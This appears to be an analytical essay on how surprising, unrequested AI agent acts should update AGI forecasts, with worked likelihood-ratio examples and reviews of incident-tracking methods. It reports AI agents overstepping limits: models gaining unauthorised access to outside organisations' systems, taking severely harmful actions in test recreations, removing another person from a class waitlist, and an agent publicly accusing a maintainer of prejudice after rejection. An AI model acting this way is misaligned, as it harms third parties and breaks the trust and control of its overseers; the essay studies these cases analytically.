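Mixed results are likely. If the emails stop when the agency already knows, but also when the file contains no address, the agent probably understood what a report was for but needed the note to think of sending one. Banning outside email would do little to distinguish a competent agent from a confused one, because both should obey the ban. None of the variants settles whether the agent should have asked the charity first.

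In a similar study, *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company, and left a legal review among the files. The review revealed that the company's main client used the company's product to watch and target an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning for the investors. When the researchers replaced the troubling material with something mundane, it never added one.

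Removing only the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%. The model disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, but in only 23% when writing to a regulator and 11% when writing to landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that it was responding partly to the recipient's financial stake, so ethical concern alone cannot explain its behaviour. Some causes became visible only after they had removed stronger ones, so researchers studying the river data should also test combinations of changes.

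### From one setting to many

An agent that passed every variant of the river task would show that it understands errors in published data and knows whom to tell. Even the museum catalogue variant poses the same kind of problem, with a table, an obvious mistake and a publisher. The agent might still be bad at calming an angry customer or working out why a machine has stopped. Evidence of general intelligence would require success in many unrelated settings. Even to measure goal-directedness alone, Everitt and colleagues would ideally use hundreds of tasks across tens of domains, but all four of their tasks involved stacking blocks.

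## How far a surprising act should move an AGI forecast

Even if an agent handled every variant of the river task well, a forecaster would still have to decide how much its success should change her forecast. Suppose she gives a system a 20% chance of having passed a stated threshold of generality, such as matching a well-educated adult on nine of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. The system then takes a useful step that nobody asked for, and she judges that a system above the threshold is twice as likely to do this as one below it. This doubles her odds from 1:4 to 1:2, raising her estimate from 20% to about 33%.

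Researchers later discover that the act disappears when they word the instructions more clearly, and that much weaker systems do the same thing under the old wording. She now puts the likelihood ratio at 1.1. Starting again from 20%, this gives her about 22%, so most of the increase has gone. The weaker systems' behaviour should matter more to her than the effect of the wording, because a competent planner would also obey a clearer instruction.

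These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the table, which gives the new estimate for three starting points and three ratios.

| Estimate before the act | After a ratio of 1.1 | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 10% | 34% |
| 20% | 22% | 33% | 71% |
| 50% | 52% | 67% | 91% |

The likelihood ratio for a surprising act is the probability that an AGI would do it divided by the probability that a system below the AGI threshold would. The first probability is a guess, since there is no undisputed example of a system above the threshold. The second can be measured, and it limits the ratio. If 40% of systems known to be below the threshold do the same thing, the ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, even if every AGI would do it. Testing weak models can therefore show, with little effort, that an impressive act is poor evidence.

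A forecaster who raises her estimate when an act occurs must also lower it a little when the act could have occurred and didn't. Suppose 10% of systems above the threshold would perform the act, and 5% of those below. Seeing the act gives a likelihood ratio of 2, and not seeing it gives a ratio of 90 to 95, which lowers a 20% estimate to about 19%. Hardly anyone makes this second adjustment. People who raise their estimates after each new incident and never lower them will end up confident of AGI whatever the systems do.

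### One case among many runs

The forecaster in the example watched one system do one task. But people usually find real incidents by searching through a very large number of runs. In July 2026 Anthropic found six runs out of the 141,006 it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

Take this as the true rate, and assume that each run is independent of the others. The chance of finding at least one case is then

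1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^141,006 ≈ 99.8%

At a tenth of the rate, the chance of the act happening at least once is still about 45%. So learning only that it happened gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, even though the rates differ tenfold.

Suppose, generously, that systems above the threshold do this ten times as often as systems below it. If a forecaster chose a single run in advance and saw it happen there, the likelihood ratio would be 10, which would raise her forecast from 20% to 71%. If she heard only that it had happened somewhere in 141,006 runs, her forecast would rise to about 36%. With ten times as many runs, at least one case would be nearly certain at either rate, so hearing of one would barely change her forecast.

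The number of cases is much more informative. Six cases, where the lower rate predicts 0.6, would favour the higher rate by about 4,500 to 1. But this ratio depends heavily on the cases being independent, and they clearly aren't, because four of the six runs repeated one evaluation in which the same model attacked the same company. Counting those four as one leaves three cases, and the ratio drops to about 67 to 1. The six runs also involved three different models, so they don't give the rate for any one system.

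The choice of which runs to include matters even more. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, most from quite different kinds of work, and found no other case as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. But when the company recreated the situation Claude Mythos 5 had faced, a faulty exercise with no permitted solution, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

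All of these rates are correct. The incident was rare mainly because the situation was rare, so a forecaster who wants to know what Mythos 5 is like should use the 80% rate. She should also note that the newer models did it less often.

### Which cases reach the public

Most people hear about unrequested acts through the news or social media, which further select for strange ones. Millions of people use AI agents, and a strange enough act by any one agent can spread widely. The chance of hearing at least one startling story this month is close to 100% whether or not AGI is near, so the story by itself has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

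The Loss of Control Observatory tries to do better by counting cases. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method. The researchers collect posts on X that mention AI, include a screenshot or a shared chat, and contain words suggesting either scheming or a reaction such as shock, surprise or fear. One language model discards the obviously irrelevant posts. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the rest from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, and the researchers count unique cases that score at least 5. On a sample of 52 posts, agreement between Claude and the human reviewers was slightly higher than agreement among the reviewers.

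Between October 2025 and March 2026, nearly 3.4 million posts yielded 698 incidents. About three-quarters of these scored 5, the lowest qualifying score, and none scored 9. The only incident that scored 8 involved an agent that had offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

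Monthly incidents rose by a factor of 4.9 over the period, from 65 to 319. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so an increase in talk about misbehaving AI can't easily explain the whole rise. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the rise may reflect greater use of agents, or more people posting good evidence. If people gave agents 4.9 times as much work, the number of incidents per task would not have changed. Nobody outside the companies knows how much work agents do, so outsiders can't turn the count into a rate.

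The more recent figures have the same problem. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) puts the total for 2026 at more than 1,600, with over 300 in July, almost twice as many as in June. The July figure covers 9 July to 7 August, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей*. In that period, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack (21 July) and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents (30 July). Both disclosures gave users unusually good reason to check what their agents were doing and to post about it.

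Changes in attention can raise or lower the number of reported incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors news reports of AI incidents, notes that incidents seem to have received more media attention recently but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The Observatory thinks its own count is too low, because somebody has to notice a case, see that it matters and post it on X. This is surely true, but an undercount biases the trend only if the share of missed cases changes. It probably will, because people stop posting about things that no longer surprise them. The Observatory's count depends partly on expressions of shock, so it could fall even if the behaviour stayed the same.

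The number of surprising acts does not measure ability either. For example, an Australian gym member's personal agent removed somebody else from the waiting list for a popular morning class to give its user the place. The agent later apologised but could not put the other person back. This is alarming in a way, but it required only the ability to use a booking page.

Training and testing also produce such acts directly. Tommy Shaffer Shane, whom The Insider quotes, says that developers train AI systems, partly on purpose and partly not, to pursue goals single-mindedly, including by overcoming restrictions and acquiring resources. The exercises in Anthropic's review prescribed no method and set no limits on where to look for the hidden information. The runs behind the incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A test that rewards persistence for that long will find some, and Anthropic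 thinks Claude would probably not have gone online at all if the instructions had explained which systems were in scope. (It later put much of the blame on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.)

### Milestones that look trivial once reached

These are reasons to discount surprising acts, but a forecaster can discount them too much. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2024 that people keep naming things only a truly intelligent machine could do, then lose interest when a machine does them. These things have included playing chess, holding a conversation, working out what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence, making art and finding new mathematical proofs. Each time, people looked at how the machine had done it and decided it was only search, statistics or a blend of earlier human work.

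Alexander offers three explanations and accepts all of them. Imitating intelligence without having it may be easier than anyone expected. People may be too vain to credit a machine with intelligence. Intelligence may also always consist of parts that don't look intelligent, so that it seems to disappear whenever someone understands them. He leans towards the last explanation. He also observes that a single advance tends to feel like a mere trick, while dismissing a long series of advances feels like changing the standard each time it is met.

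Both feelings can be correct. If twenty milestones each deserved a likelihood ratio of 1.1, none would move a forecast by more than two or three percentage points, but multiplied together they would raise a forecast of 20% to about 63%. Someone who rounded each ratio down to 1 would still be at 20%. The combined ratio should be smaller than this calculation gives, though still more than 1, because the milestones aren't independent. Many of them were reached through the same improvements in language models.

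Some of the shifting that Alexander describes is also legitimate. Before 1997 it was reasonable to think that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would be good at other things too. Deep Blue beat him and could do nothing else, which lowered the ratio for chess. An explanation of how a system works, however dull, justifies lowering the ratio only if it shows that a much narrower system could have done the same.

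In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) give the opposite warning, urging researchers to stop making AGI claims because of surprising results. They were responding mainly to the excitement over a 2023 study, which found that a language model's internal activity could be used to predict where places are on a map. Many readers concluded that the model had learned a map of the world and understood it. Altmeyer and colleagues looked for similar patterns in systems that nobody would call intelligent.

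One experiment used a small, untrained neural network. It was fed data about places, including a noisy version of each location mixed with many irrelevant numbers. A simple statistical model, known as a linear probe, could then read approximate locations from the network's activity, and plotting them gave a rough world map. Another experiment took a standard technique for summarising data, which is ordinary algebra with no understanding of economies, and applied it to the interest rates on US government bonds. The two main numbers it produced closely followed the average level of rates and the gap between long-term and short-term rates, which economists watch as a sign of the economy's health.

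The most telling experiment used a language model trained to classify statements by the US central bank. A probe on the model's internal activity could predict inflation to some extent. To test whether this meant the model had learned some economics from its training text, the researchers gave it made-up sentences about birds, including one about returning the number of doves to target to avoid "dovelation". The probe predicted higher inflation when the number of birds was growing and lower inflation when it was shrinking, and the effect was only somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices.

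These experiments work like the forecaster's test of weaker systems. If an untrained network produces a map, finding a map is not much evidence of understanding. Altmeyer and colleagues also describe the bias that leads people to overrate such evidence. People with this bias consider how well a result fits their hypothesis but not how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false, which leaves out half of the likelihood ratio.

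The experiments are limited evidence about agents. The untrained network received the locations as input in a degraded form, so it had much less to do than a model that reads about places. All three experiments also concern patterns inside a system rather than its actions, and an untrained network that yields a map still can't notice that a client has moved and correct an invoice.

Altmeyer and colleagues would treat AGI as a hypothesis that has to pass severe tests, and put the burden of proof on whoever asserts it. This rule is good for announcing that AGI has arrived but less suitable for forecasting, because evidence too weak to pass a severe test should still move an estimate slightly. A forecaster who waits for proof will make Alexander's mistake twenty times. Both problems shrink if she writes down her ratios before the acts occur, when she doesn't yet know which result she will have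 to explain.

### What makes a good early marker

People have found it hard to agree in advance on a marker for AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that no event will do for AGI what a fire alarm does for fire. It cites a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students in groups were much less likely to react because they saw each other staying calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false, but it solves this problem because people know that everyone else has heard it and that nobody will look foolish for leaving.

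Unrequested behaviour is much more like the smoke, because each incident has a plausible innocent explanation and observers look to one another to see whether it is respectable to be impressed. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer on the essay, gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of an event that could have served as an alarm, if people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, but there had been no such agreement.

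Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a more methodical approach in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. They would ask experts which milestones lead to some important kind of AI, and draw a diagram of which milestones depend on which. A good canary is a milestone that many others depend on, because reaching it would make several further advances possible. Experts may still disagree, but they have to explain why a milestone matters before anyone reaches it.

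Acting without being asked would make a poor canary, since little else seems to depend on it. The ability to recognise that an approach is failing and find a better one looks more promising. Long projects in almost any field depend on it, and the leading models were still bad at it in Epoch's tests in November. An unrequested act is therefore of interest as a canary when it displays an ability like that one.

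### Comparison with direct measures

A forecaster can also measure abilities directly. One measure is a broad index such as Epoch's, where the highest score is now 174. Another is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take such a person a day or more.

These measures have the great advantage of counting failures as well as successes. The number of questions each model attempted is known, and different models attempt the same ones. The measures also have serious weaknesses. Developers train for benchmarks, and a score can depend on the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. Software tasks are only one kind of work. Models with nearly equal index scores can differ clearly on real work, as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did when Epoch's staff marked them by hand. A high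 index score is therefore far from proof of generality, but it summarises much more evidence than a single incident.

A surprising act should move a forecast less when the forecaster already has evidence of the same ability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of systems above her threshold would reach a certain set of scores, against 10% of those below. That ratio of 9 takes her from 20% to 69%. The same system then repairs a fault nobody had mentioned. Without the scores, she might have given this act a ratio of 2, but because of them she already expected the system to be capable of such things. If the ratio is only 1.2 once she allows for that, she moves from 69% to 73%. Using the full 2 would count the same ability twice and take her to 82%.

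Three surprising acts, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a 20% forecast to 67% if they were independent. But if they all came from one habit the model picked up in training, the second and third would add very little.

An act deserves more weight when it involves something that no existing test covers. One example is the July agents' division of labour, which surprised Ajeya Cotra even though she follows the field closely. Ordinary benchmarks test one agent at a time, so they don't measure what hundreds of agents can organise. The sensible response is to build a test for this and find out how often, and in which kinds of work, other groups of agents can do the same. The incident would then have helped forecasters mainly by showing them what to measure.

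### The same act as a warning of danger

People who track these incidents professionally usually assess how dangerous they are. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. It scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception, but not for how clever the agent was. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels for policymakers, and a system could reach a higher level without becoming any more general. Level 0 means no sign of loss of control anywhere, level 1 means signs only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use.

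A single case can be much stronger evidence of danger than of AGI. One well-documented case is enough to prove that an AI agent can break into an outside company without being told to. But no single case can prove that a system matches people across most cognitive tasks, because that is a claim about breadth. Estimating how often such break-ins will happen raises the same problems with counts and denominators as before.

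Accident forecasts and AGI forecasts also affect decisions differently. Suppose an incident doubles someone's estimate of a serious accident this year from 2% to 4%. The change is small and an accident remains unlikely, but a precaution that would reliably prevent the accident at a thirtieth of its cost is now worth taking, which it wasn't at 2%. The same change in an AGI forecast would seldom affect what anyone did next week.

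In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort from how little harm the Hugging Face attack did. He compares this to a patient diagnosed with early cancer who decides it can't be serious because the first symptom is a mild cough. A mild first case shows that the danger is real, but if the danger tends to grow, it is weak evidence that later cases will also be mild. The comparison is fair if there are independent reasons to expect growth, and Alexander's is that AI has kept getting better at such things.

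He was also puzzled that Sam Altman, who had read the literature on AI risk, seemed shaken by something so predictable. If Altman had already been nearly certain that agents would do this, the attack should hardly have changed his estimate. In 2024 Alexander had expected the opposite reaction, writing that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". Altman said that the attack was the first security incident he had felt viscerally, and that OpenAI had paused training because of it. The pause made sense even if the agents were nowhere near AGI, because they had already broken into another company.
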